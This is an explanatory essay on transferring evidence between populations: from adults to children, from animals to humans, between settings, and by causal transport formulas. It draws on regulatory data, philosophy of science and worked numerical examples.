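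Cancer trials give a larger sample but a weaker test. In *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) examined 379 trials and found 101 claims that a treatment's effect differed between groups of patients. They rated each claim's credibility with a standard checklist but did not look for later confirmation. No claim scored high and only seven scored moderate. The typical trial looked at eight patient characteristics, and only one of the 379 corrected for the number of comparisons. With that many comparisons, some groups will appear to respond differently by chance.

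Given this record, when AI advice that a drug works less well in women or in people over 65 rests only on one trial's subgroup analysis, the better presumption is that the relative effect is about the same for them as for everyone else. The record doesn't show that real differences are rare, because a trial can only reveal differences among the people it enrolled, and investigators often exclude the people they expect to respond differently.

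### From adults to children

The American drug regulator, the FDA, has a long record of applying adult results to children. It lets companies rely on adult evidence if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both groups. The less sure it is, the more evidence from children it asks for. Burckart's *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions* gives the results for 166 products that the agency assessed between 1998 and 2008.

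| Reliance on adult evidence | What the FDA asked for in children | Products | New or wider approval for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two full efficacy trials | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| None | Cancer drugs, tested in stages | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Partial | One trial large enough to test efficacy | 67 | 35 (52%) |
| Partial | One trial giving weaker evidence of efficacy | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Partial | Mainly evidence on how response changes with drug levels | 26 | 19 (73%) |
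| Complete | Drug levels in the body, and safety | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Complete | Safety only | 14 | 6 (43%) |

The 90% approval rate reflects the FDA's presumption that adult results carry over to children. It doesn't prove that they do, because nobody tested whether those drugs worked in children. The best test of the presumption is the row of 67 products for which the agency thought the adult evidence relevant but still wanted a proper efficacy trial in children. About half of those products then received a new or wider approval.

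That rate does not measure the chance that an adult treatment works in a child. The FDA chose the products in this row, and they were neither the most nor the least obvious cases for transfer. Approval is also an imperfect measure of success, because a drug that works can fail to be approved for other reasons. *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy in Pediatric Drug Development* (Mulugeta, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 86 trials of drugs for which the FDA relied on adult evidence and investigators chose children's doses to match adult drug levels. Of these, 66 led to approval for all the children studied. In 13 of the other 20, investigators had not shown that the drug worked or had not evaluated this well enough. The remaining seven failed because investigators could not establish a dose or the trial had too few children.

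A children's trial may also measure something different from the adult one. Mezher (2018), in *FDA Analysis Shows Similar Success Rates for Pediatric Trials*, reports that pediatric trials failed more often when their main outcome differed from the adult trial's. Such a failure could come from a poor choice of outcome, even if children respond as adults do.

The kind of drug makes a large difference. More than half the products that Mulugeta and colleagues studied were antivirals, which act on a virus that is the same in a child as in an adult. Among 112 children's efficacy trials submitted to the FDA between 2012 and 2016, all 27 trials of antivirals and other anti-infective drugs succeeded, compared with 12 of 19 in psychiatry and two of six for pain relief and anaesthesia. Psychiatric drugs and painkillers often fail in adult trials too, which explains some of the gap. Still, someone asking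 about an antibiotic for a child can start with much more confidence than someone asking about an antidepressant.

Many transfers from adults to children are never tested. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that, ten years after the drugs were approved, companies had completed only 59.5% of the required children's studies. Research outside drug approval has similar gaps. *Children in reviews* found that only 37 of 408 reviews contained enough data to compare effects in children and adults. If companies put off the studies they expect to go badly, the completed ones will make transfer look more reliable than it is.

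Meanwhile, the FDA has come to rely more on adult evidence. *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023) covers 125 drugs whose labels gained information for children between 2015 and 2020. The agency fully accepted adult evidence of efficacy for 51% of them, up from 34% between 2009 and 2014. The increase shows that regulators have become more willing to presume that adult evidence applies to children, perhaps with good reason. A model can't use it alone to establish that such transfers are safe, because it doesn't measure how many turned out well.

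### From animals to people

Estimates of how often animal results carry over to people range from under 5% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments. Among treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The approval rate was 1% for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and 20% for cancer, though the cancer figure is based on only 15 treatments.

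They also report 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. They calculated this by comparing the share of animal studies that were positive with the share of clinical studies that were positive, for treatments with at least five animal studies. The 86% is not the chance that a treatment which works in mice will work in people. The comparison excludes treatments that never reached people. For 31% of those that did, the first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical one, so it could not have predicted that clinical result.

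Approval has its own problems as a measure of success. Companies may abandon a drug for lack of money, and a treatment can help people without winning approval. *The 5% Problem* reports that some researchers take the figure as proof that animal research has outlived its usefulness, while others still consider animals indispensable in their own fields.

*Animal to human translation*, an earlier review, reports that researchers followed 101 articles announcing promising treatments based on animal data. Sixteen of the treatments reached clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. It is 75% among treatments that someone chose to test in people and about 12% among all the announcements.

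The definition of success matters just as much. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. Of the 83 drugs it classified, three had won approval as new treatments for the injury tested in the animals. Another four had approval for that injury with some qualification, for example because a similar drug had come first, and 29 more had approval for a different condition. The success rate is 3.6%, 8.4% or 43%, depending on which approvals we count.

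Entwistle and colleagues describe 3.6% as the true success rate for new treatments, and probably an upper limit because failed animal studies often go unpublished. A stronger reason to think it is too high for animal results in general is that they drew the 83 drugs from studies that had already led towards trials in people, which leaves out the many treatments that never got that far. But they also excluded treatments already in routine use, which are the most likely to work.

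Not all of these failures came from the transfer itself. Only 18% of the animal studies that Entwistle and colleagues reviewed clearly used an adequate method of randomisation, so many of the original results may have been wrong even for the animals. Other failures came from testing treatments under conditions that patients rarely meet. Ineichen and colleagues describe stroke treatments that researchers tested on young, healthy animals, and cardiac arrest experiments in which animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes, compared with about 19.4 minutes for people. Someone deciding whether to trust a mouse study needn't separate these causes, because failed advice is equally bad whatever the cause.

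Harms need a separate presumption. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* cites an industry analysis of 182 drugs. When a drug had a given toxic effect in animals, it also had that effect in people 43% of the time. When animals showed no such effect, people showed none 86% of the time. Most drugs don't have any given toxic effect in the first place, so the 86% figure is weaker evidence for relying on clean animal studies than it may seem.

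*Six decades of evidence* gives the other figures needed to work out how much the animal studies added. They detected 48% of the toxic effects that later appeared in people and correctly showed no toxicity in 84% of cases where none appeared. Together, the four figures imply that about 20% of the possible effects occurred in people. Always predicting "no toxicity" without looking at the animal results would therefore have been right 80% of the time, and a clean animal study raises that only to 86%. A toxic result makes a larger difference, raising the probability of toxicity in people from 20% to 43%.

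Even these figures come from a selected group of drugs. Companies drop many compounds that poison animals, so nobody learns what they would have done to people. The drugs that reached people despite a toxic result may be those whose makers had reason to think the result wouldn't apply. If so, a toxic result in animals deserves more weight than 43% implies.

### Wider approvals and other countries

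Regulators also approve drugs for a wider range of adults than the trials covered. *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals* (Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) compared the FDA's approvals of 105 drugs from 2015 to 2017 with the trials behind them. For 21 of the drugs (20%), the approval was broader than the trial population in disease severity, disease type or the other drugs patients were taking. Severity was the most common difference. For example, the main trial of edaravone for the nerve disease ALS enrolled recently diagnosed patients who still functioned well, but the approval covers ALS in general.

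Models often offer figures like that 20% as precedent, but Feldman and colleagues counted how often the FDA presumed a transfer, not how often the presumption proved right. The 21 approvals they counted include some where the trial had enrolled very few of the relevant patients, rather than none. Checking the presumptions would take follow-up studies, which Feldman and colleagues note are often late or never completed. A patient can therefore infer from an approval that experts judged the transfer reasonable, but not that anyone has tested it in similar patients.

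Findings about social programmes have transferred less reliably than findings about most drugs. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt pooled hundreds of evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers to poor families. She used the existing studies to predict whether the effect in another study would be positive or negative. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, the prediction was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

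Getting the direction right is a lenient standard, so 61% is a weak result. But many of these programmes have small effects, and when the true effect is close to zero, a prediction with the wrong sign may be only slightly off. The evaluated programmes are also not a random sample, because researchers need a willing partner and tend to study programmes that seem promising. Vivalt found smaller effects when governments ran a programme than when charities or academics did. A ministry relying on a charity's pilot should therefore expect a smaller effect than the pilot achieved, even among similar families.

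The same pattern appears in medicine in a milder form. *Generalizing results of randomized trials to clinical practice* (2006), an informal review, found no good evidence that simple drug treatments work less well in ordinary patients than in trials. Surgery and other complex procedures had more room to vary, and moving a treatment to a different health-care system could change its effect considerably. Unlike a tablet, which contains the same drug everywhere, an operation or a school programme depends on the people who carry it out.

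### Choosing which record to use

Each of these records describes a *reference class*, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one for their success rate to be informative. But every case belongs to many classes. An antidepressant for a teenager could be grouped with adult results applied to children, with psychiatric drugs, or with drugs in general, and those classes have different success rates. A narrow class is more similar to the new case but contains fewer past cases. Only four of the 112 children's trials tested cancer drugs, so a parent can learn almost nothing from the fact that one succeeded.

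Three questions narrow the choice:

- What changes between the source and the target? It may be the patients' age, the disease itself, the species or the people delivering the treatment. The most serious change should determine the class.
- What is the advice carrying over? A class that records whether a treatment won approval can't show whether a 25% reduction in risk will stay at 25%.
- Who decided which cases entered the record? If investigators followed up only the promising ones, the rate is too high for a case that nobody has screened.

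It is best to answer these questions before asking the model whether the advice applies, because someone who has already reached a conclusion can easily find a class that supports it. The following starting points are judgements based on the records above, not measured probabilities.

| Transfer | Starting presumption |
|---|---|
| Between patients with the same disease who differ by degree, for a simple drug | The relative effect is about the same |
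| From adults to children with the same disease | The drug probably works if it acts on the same target, such as a virus; otherwise the question is open |
| To a different health system, or for a surgical or social programme | The direction is somewhat more likely than not to hold, and the size may change a lot |
| To a different disease | None, until there is a good argument that the treatment acts on something both diseases share |
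| From animals to people | The treatment probably won't prove useful, though it may deserve a trial |

The presumption weakens down the table because more of the link between treatment and result is in doubt. Two groups of adults with the same disease usually share the process that the drug acts on, so the remaining question is how much the drug helps. A different disease may not involve that process at all. None of the records above directly measures transfers between diseases, which is a further reason not to presume success. When the evidence comes from a different species, researchers have often created the disease artificially, and the body, the dose and the timing of treatment may also differ.

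The son's case fits the first row fairly well. Aspirin and enoxaparin are simple drugs, and his mother, like the people in the trial, is at risk of clots after a hip operation. He can start by presuming that enoxaparin prevents about the same proportion of clots relative to aspirin as it did in the trial, and then look up how common clots are after a broken hip. If they are more common than after planned surgery, the same proportion would mean more clots prevented, so the choice of drug would matter more for her. He needs a separate comparison for bleeding, since a drug that prevents more clots may also cause more bleeds.

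The person on dialysis could also fit the first row, because they have the same diseased arteries as the trial participants and a higher risk. But if much of their risk comes from kinds of heart disease that a statin doesn't prevent, they belong closer to the row for a different disease. When two rows fit, it is safer to start with the weaker presumption and strengthen it if the details support doing so. So the 17% reduction in vascular deaths is an optimistic guess for someone on dialysis, and they need to find out how much of their own risk a statin could affect.

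## Finding the differences that matter

The son could list many differences between his mother and the patients in the trial. She is 82, she had a fall, she takes other medicines, and she may live in a different country. A difference matters only if it changes what the treatment does, and most don't. To find the few that do, he needs an explanation of how the treatment produces its result, because that shows where a difference could interfere. Philosophers of science call the process that produces the result a *mechanism*.

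How closely someone has to compare the two cases depends on what they want to know. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, separates three questions: whether a treatment will have some effect in the target case, whether the effect will be similar, and how large it will be. Predicting the size of an effect takes stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one, and those assumptions need more evidence. Someone on dialysis who asks whether a statin could help at all needs to know only that it still acts on something that could kill them. To weigh the benefit against a side effect, they also need to know how much the statin lowers their risk.

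### Writing out the steps

The method starts with a chain of steps from the treatment to the outcome. At each step, the person asks whether the target could differ from the source. For a statin and a person on dialysis, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Step | Could dialysis make a difference? |
|---|---|
| The drug reaches the liver | Probably not much, though other medicines could interfere |
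| It blocks an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol | Unlikely, since the enzyme is the same |
| LDL cholesterol in the blood falls | A blood test can show whether it does |
| Fatty deposits in the arteries grow more slowly and rupture less often | Possibly, because kidney failure also hardens arteries with calcium |
| Fewer people die of heart disease | Probably, because kidney failure shifts heart disease towards kinds that a statin may not prevent |

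A study showing that statins lower LDL cholesterol in people on dialysis would settle the first three rows together, since a failure at any of them would show up in the blood test. It would leave open the last two rows, which are the most likely to differ. *When the parts are greater than the whole*, an article on how to put treatments into practice, also recommends splitting a mechanism into parts. Researchers can then ask how the setting might affect each part, which is more useful than observing that context matters.

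The differences at a given step can be of several kinds. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sorts them into three levels, which a simple equation makes clearer:

effect = *b* + *g* × *W*

Here *W* is the amount of an effect modifier, *g* is how much each unit of it adds to the effect, and *b* is the effect without it. Suppose a new course raises pupils' test scores by 2 points, plus 1 point for each weekly hour of extra tutoring. If pupils in the source average four hours, the course raises their average score by 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 points.

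- At the first level, the target has a different amount of the modifier. If pupils there average one hour of tutoring, the predicted effect is 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 points.
- At the second level, the modifier acts differently. In Khosrowi's example, classmates in the target look down on pupils who need tutoring, which hurts their confidence and their marks. If each hour costs a point, the effect is 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 point.
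- At the third level, the mechanism itself differs. If the pupils don't speak the language of the course, it may do nothing for them, however much tutoring they get.

People pay most attention to the first level, because studies report the average age or blood pressure of their participants and anyone can compare those with the target's. But a correction for the amount of tutoring is right only if tutoring works the same way in both places. Without evidence that it does, the prediction of 3 points may be wrong, even though it is precise.

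### What the treatment needs, and what else it does

Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen in the air. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such conditions *support factors*, the other things a cause needs to produce its effect. A study's participants may all have had the necessary support factors. The researchers would then have had no reason to record them, and comparing participants could not have shown that they mattered. So the person has to look for what was ordinary in the source but might be missing from the target, as well as for what is unusual about the target.

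*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) retells one of Cartwright's examples. A programme in Tamil Nadu, India, offered mothers food and advice on nutrition, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's bodies probably responded to food in much the same way in both places, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. Families also used much of the extra food to replace meals for other members. The programme depended on mothers controlling what their children ate, and in Bangladesh many didn't.

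A treatment can also do harm in the target through a mechanism that hardly mattered in the source. Howick and colleagues give the example of benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug that worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients in ordinary use. They argue that doctors should have suspected the danger from what they already knew about ageing, since the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers. The son's mother might likewise bleed more easily on enoxaparin than the trial's patients did, even if it prevents clots just as well, because the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, which also weaken with age.

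Conversely, the mechanism that causes harm may exist only in the source case. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) describes d-limonene, a chemical that causes kidney tumours in male rats. The damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, so the finding could not establish a danger to people.

The hardest differences to find are those that leave the original mechanism intact but cancel its effect. By 1933 the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow had strong evidence that cholesterol in the diet causes diseased arteries in rabbits, and that the same mechanism exists in people. But rats and some other animals that don't live on plants could eat cholesterol without developing the disease, which suggested that something in them counteracted its effect. People might have had the same protection, and checking every step of the rabbit mechanism in people would not have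 ruled this out, because the protection was not one of the steps.

### Choosing between rats and mice

The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this kind of search into a method he called *comparative process tracing* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. They then compare source and target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that would affect the result. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that late stages are especially informative. If every earlier difference has to pass through a later stage to affect the outcome, researchers can check that stage and skip the ones before it.

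Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould that grows on peanuts and other crops. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that 70% of rainbow trout developed liver tumours on a diet containing 8 parts per billion, while a standard strain of laboratory mouse developed none at 150,000. Rats also get cancer from it. People who ate contaminated food had more liver cancer than others, but many of them had hepatitis B, which can itself cause liver cancer. Nobody could ethically run a trial on people, so researchers had to ask whether people were more like rats or more like mice.

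Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound. Other enzymes neutralise some of it. The rest attaches to DNA and damages it, causing mutations that can lead to cancer.

At the first stage, mouse liver makes the dangerous compound about twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver, so comparing this stage alone would wrongly suggest that mice are the most vulnerable of the three. The difference at the second stage matters more, because mouse liver neutralises the compound about 50 times as fast as rat liver. As a result, aflatoxin binds to the DNA of mice at only 1.2% of the rate in rats. Human liver, like rat liver, is poor at neutralising the compound, and Steel concluded that the rat is the better model for humans.

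Researchers later tested this explanation by breeding mice without the gene for the neutralising enzyme. Aflatoxin caused 112 times as much DNA damage in these mice as in ordinary mice. If something else had been protecting mice, removing the enzyme should have made little difference.

However, researchers who compared only the second stage would also have misjudged the risk to people. Human liver has almost none of this neutralising activity, far less than rat liver, so they would have expected people to be much more sensitive than rats. Eaton and colleagues report that DNA damage in human liver cells is closer to that in rats than this difference would suggest. Another enzyme may make up for part of the gap, and human cells may repair their DNA better. Someone who compares the DNA damage itself doesn't need to know about either, because the damage already reflects both. This is a good reason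 to compare source and target as close to the outcome as possible. However, much of the human evidence here came from cells in a dish, which can behave differently from cells in a living liver.

### The extrapolator's circle

Steel designed his method to answer an objection he called the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose a treatment X works in the source by changing Z, which changes the outcome Y. To justify carrying the result over, it seems we need to know that X changes Z and Z changes Y in the target too. But anyone who knows both already knows that X changes Y in the target, and doesn't need the source.

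The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this argument against animal experiments in the 1990s. They accepted using animals to suggest ideas about people, but said that testing those ideas on an animal required it to share the relevant causes with people and have no causally relevant differences. They saw little reason to expect this, because evolution often produces the same function by different means. Birds and mammals both fill their blood with oxygen, but their lungs have different structures. People, rats and pigs can all clear phenol from their bodies, but people do it mostly by one reaction, which pigs largely lack, while rats use that reaction and a second one about equally.

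Even closely related species can react differently to the same chemical, as rats and mice do to aflatoxin. LaFollette and Shanks cite evidence that cancer tests in rats and mice give the same result for only about 70% of chemicals tested. In another comparison, 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause cancer in people caused it in rats. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that only human studies could show that an animal was similar enough to people, and those are the studies animal tests are meant to avoid.

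Their examples are good evidence against assuming that two species share a mechanism because they are related or because their organs do the same job. The rule against any relevant difference is harder to defend. Rats and people handle aflatoxin differently at more than one stage, but Eaton and colleagues still consider the rat a useful guide to the human risk. *Evaluating animal models* calls LaFollette and Shanks's classification influential but flawed. *Models and mechanisms*, which proposes comparative process tracing, requires more of a theory of transfer than they did. The theory must explain how a transfer can be justified despite relevant differences, and how anyone could establish this with limited information about the target.

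Steel answers that we can know part of the target's mechanism without knowing all of it. We need to compare only the stages likely to differ, and we can tell which those are from experience with related species or similar chemicals. Howick and colleagues reply that this is still circular. They argue that the rat experiments in the aflatoxin case were redundant, because researchers established the similarities between rats and people by studying human samples. They also ask how anyone could know that every effect passes through the stage chosen for comparison, since a treatment might affect the outcome by a route nobody has discovered.

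The first of these criticisms goes too far. As Howick and colleagues themselves point out, the human studies were laboratory tests that didn't measure cancer. Such tests can show that aflatoxin damages human DNA, but not that the damage produces tumours in a living body. The rat experiments did show this for rats, so each body of evidence covers something the other leaves out. Williamson defends transfers on the same grounds, arguing that evidence about the target can be too weak to establish an effect alone but still strong enough to show that the source is a good guide. The World Health Organization's cancer agency reasoned this way about benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke. It found no studies that had measured both people's exposure to the chemical and their rates of cancer, but it classed it as a cause of human cancer because the animal evidence was excellent and the mechanism in people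 was similar.

The second criticism is stronger, because a comparison can't account for a route that nobody has discovered. The same agency's ratings of DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, are an example. Researchers had established by 1982 that DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of the danger to people, because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to come from a process that didn't matter in humans. By 2011 researchers had found other routes from DEHP to cancer, some of which did matter in humans, and the agency raised the rating again.

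Khosrowi (2019) adds that the method is less useful when nobody in the target has yet been exposed to the cause. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers could look for traces of the mechanism and work out what had caused the cancer. When a government considers a new policy, the late stages that Steel wants to compare haven't happened yet. Borrowed medical advice often falls between these two cases. The person asking hasn't taken the drug, but similar people may have, and someone may have measured its effects on their blood or arteries even if no trial followed them until they died.

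### When a known mechanism misleads

Howick and colleagues accept that results often fail to transfer. Besides benoxaprofen and the nutrition programme, they mention that even the most effective antidepressants for adults have doubtful effects in children. A trial's average result can also mislead about the people in the trial. In a European trial of surgery to clear the main arteries in the neck, the operation appeared to raise the overall risk of death by about half a percentage point, but a later analysis found that it helped patients whose arteries were severely narrowed. Howick and colleagues doubt that knowledge of mechanisms can reliably prevent such mistakes, for four reasons.

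The first is that this knowledge is often incomplete. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, and certain drugs reduce them, so doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives. In a trial, 4.5% of patients on two of these drugs died of heart-rhythm problems or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. Each step of the doctors' reasoning had seemed sound, but they had missed a way that the drugs could kill people.

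Researchers learn most mechanisms in laboratories, where they exclude anything that might interfere, so the mechanism also has to hold outside the laboratory. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of liver enzymes that break down many drugs and hormones. But a clinical study found that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroid hormones, presumably because the body compensated.

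Their third reason is that the same mechanism can produce opposite results. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes deepen depression. So even if two groups share a mechanism, it may not behave the same way in both. The fourth reason is the extrapolator's circle.

Williamson answers each of these objections. Researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing their details, for example by finding the same effect across many related species. Trials exclude so many patients that they have the same difficulty as laboratory studies. And when a drug has opposite effects in different people, doctors need to understand the mechanism to work out who will benefit. These replies show that mechanisms are worth studying, but researchers can still miss a route, as they did with the heart patients, who died as a result.

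Howick and colleagues also see some use for mechanisms. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. Doctors can tell the two apart with a scan, so they know which patients a trial's result applies to. Most mechanisms are less certain and harder to observe than the causes of a stroke, which have been clear for centuries and can be seen directly on a scan. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of transfer but cannot solve it, and often helps most as a warning.

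Warnings are easier to justify because a single broken step can be enough to stop a transfer, which needs every step to hold and nothing else to interfere. But a broken step rules out an effect only if nothing else can produce it, and for DEHP something else could. A mechanism that seems to rule out a harm therefore deserves as much suspicion as one that suggests a benefit.

### Questions to ask about a difference

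These questions put the method into a form that someone can use on borrowed advice:

1. What are the steps between the treatment and the outcome I care about?
2. At which steps is the target most likely to differ, and why there?
3. What is the latest step that anyone has measured in people like those in the target, and what did they find?
4. What did the source have that the treatment needed, such as close monitoring, skilled staff or another medicine, and does the target have it too?
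5. What else does the treatment do, and could the target be more vulnerable to it?
6. Does the target have anything that would cancel the effect?
7. Would the difference change the baseline risk, the size of the effect or its direction?
8. What finding would show that this reasoning is wrong, and has anyone looked for it?

An AI model will answer all of these fluently, but it can write a plausible mechanism for almost any transfer. It could tell the son that a broken bone sets off clotting before the operation, so his mother needs the stronger drug and enoxaparin's advantage over aspirin will be larger. It could also tell him that clots may start to form before she receives either drug, so the choice between them will matter less. These explanations start from the same fact but make opposite predictions, and neither gives him a reason to change his mind without evidence that favours it.

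A mechanism should count only if it has evidence separate from the result it is meant to explain, and if that evidence could have contradicted it. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* explains that a trial of whether a treatment works can indicate that some mechanism exists, but doesn't normally reveal its details. A study that measures a step between the treatment and its effect can reveal them. As an example of evidence that could have contradicted a mechanism, human liver might have turned out to neutralise aflatoxin as fast as mouse liver does, and then the rat would have been the wrong model.

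The person on dialysis can apply both tests by asking what share of deaths among dialysis patients is caused by blocked arteries. Researchers can count those deaths without running a statin trial, and the share could be high or low. If the model can't cite such a figure, the mechanism it proposes is only an idea for a study, and the person should return to the starting presumption.

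## Testing the transfer with a causal diagram

Comparing mechanisms produces a list of differences that could matter. Some can be corrected for, such as when the target population has more old people and the treatment works less well in them. Others make it impossible to infer the effect in the target from the source result. In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim give a method for telling the two kinds apart. The user draws a diagram of what causes what, marks where the two populations may differ, and applies rules that can yield a formula for the effect in the target. The proofs are technical, but simple cases need only arithmetic.

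### Drawing two populations at once

A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A very simple one for the statin question is:

```
statin → LDL cholesterol → death from heart disease ← age
```

Whoever draws the diagram also makes a claim by leaving out an arrow. Here there is no arrow straight from the statin to death, so the claim is that the drug affects deaths only through cholesterol. A dashed line joins two variables if something unmeasured affects both. Diseased arteries, for example, lead doctors to prescribe statins and also cause deaths.

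Because of such hidden causes, comparing people who take a drug with people who don't can give a wrong estimate of its effect. Suppose 12% of statin users die and 8% of non-users do. The drug could still lower everyone's risk if the users were sicker to begin with. Pearl writes P(death | statin) for the risk among people who happen to take a statin, and P(death | do(statin)) for the risk if everyone took one. The *do-operator* in the second expression means that we delete every arrow into the statin, set it to "yes" for everyone, and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. A randomised trial removes those arrows in practice, because chance rather than the doctor's judgement decides who takes the drug.

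Pearl and Bareinboim put the source and the target in one causal diagram, called a *selection diagram*, by adding *selection nodes*, written S. An arrow from S to a variable means that whatever determines the variable may work differently in the two populations. For example, S points to age if the target population is older, and to death if kidney failure changes how people die of heart disease.

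Omitting a selection node is a stronger claim than adding one, because it assumes that the mechanism determining that variable is the same in both populations. A diagram with no S on death implies that people on dialysis die of heart disease at the same rate as trial participants of the same age with the same cholesterol. Adding a node only allows for a possible difference, so a cautious person will want to add many. But if every variable has a node, no mechanism can be assumed to be the same in both populations, and the source experiment is no help.

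A node on the treatment does not make the transfer less reliable. Doctors in the target may prescribe statins more freely, which changes who takes the drug but not its effect.

An effect is *transportable* if we can calculate it from experiments in the source and ordinary observations in both populations, and if every causal model that fits the diagram gives the same answer. The equation we use to calculate the effect is called the *transport formula*.

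### Three corrections for what looks like the same difference

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the idea with a trial in Los Angeles and a question about New York, where nobody has run one. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a treatment raises the share of young people who recover by 10 percentage points and the share of old people by 2. In Los Angeles 70% of people are young, so the average benefit is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. In New York only 30% are young. If each age group benefits as much there as in Los Angeles, the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. The diagram and the formula are:

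```
S → age → recovery ← treatment

P*(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | do(treatment), age) × P*(age)
```

P stands for Los Angeles, P* for New York, and Σ for the sum over age groups. We apply the formula once with the treatment and once without, and subtract. The formula is correct only if no selection node belongs on recovery, meaning that people of the same age recover at the same rate in both cities under the same treatment. Statisticians have re-weighted results like this for about a century, but the precise statement of when it is valid is newer.

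Now suppose the trial recorded whether people had an online account with their clinic, instead of their age. In Los Angeles all the young people had an account and none of the old people did, so the benefit in the trial was 10 points for people with an account and 2 points for people without one. In New York 30% of people have an account, so re-weighting by accounts gives 4.4 points again.

But this time New York's clinics simply introduced accounts later. The city has the same mix of ages as Los Angeles, and an account does nothing for anyone's recovery. The true benefit is 7.6 points, and the correction has spoiled a right answer. (Pearl and Bareinboim's own example uses language skills in place of accounts.)

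```
S → account ← age → recovery ← treatment

P*(recovery | do(treatment)) = P(recovery | do(treatment))
```

This formula assumes that the two cities have the same mix of ages and that each age group recovers at the same rate under the same treatment. The mistake was to assume the same of people without accounts. Out of every 100 New Yorkers, 70 have no account, and 40 of those 70 are young. The average benefit for the 70 is (40 × 10 + 30 × 2) ÷ 70, or about 6.6 points, compared with 2 for people without accounts in Los Angeles.

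The figures could be identical in both situations, with a characteristic that falls from 70% to 30% and benefits of 10 and 2 points. Further analysis of those figures would not show which formula is right. The analyst has to know why the characteristic is rarer in New York. So a figure that an AI model has "adjusted for differences between the populations" may be worse than the original.

In the third example, a variable such as a blood marker lies between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 10% of treated people with the marker die, and 30% of treated people without it. In Los Angeles the treatment produces the marker in 80% of people, so the risk of death with treatment is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In New York it produces the marker in only 50%, so the risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

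```
treatment → marker → death,   treatment → death,   S → marker

P*(death | do(treatment)) = Σ P(death | do(treatment), marker) × P*(marker | treatment)
```

The weights come from the marker's frequency among *treated* New Yorkers. If half the city takes the treatment and 10% of untreated people have the marker, its frequency in the whole city is 30%. Using that figure instead would give a risk of 24%.

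The formula assumes that the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both who takes the treatment and who has the marker, because the New York figure comes from observing people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. If that assumption is doubtful, a short trial in New York that measured only the marker could supply the figure. The formula also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the marker and death. If general good health did, people with the marker in New York might be healthier than people with it in Los Angeles. A hidden factor can affect both treatment and death without making the formula wrong, because the risks of death come from a randomised trial.

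This formula is hard to justify for someone on dialysis when lower cholesterol is the marker. It applies only when there is no selection node on death, and kidney failure is a good reason to put one there.

### When no formula exists

In larger diagrams, the right formula is hard to find by thinking about the story, so Pearl and Bareinboim give a test. You first delete the arrows into the treatment, then trace every path from a selection node to the outcome, whichever way its arrows point. Holding age fixed, which means comparing only people of the same age, blocks the path S → age → recovery. If holding some set of characteristics fixed blocks every path, and all of them were measured before treatment, re-weighting by those characteristics is correct.

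When two arrows on a path point into the same variable, holding that variable fixed opens the path instead of blocking it. Two coin tosses, for example, are unrelated, but once we know that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us the second was tails. In the account example, the path S → account ← age → recovery is blocked until someone holds the account fixed. This is why the overall result carried over but the separate results for people with and without accounts did not.

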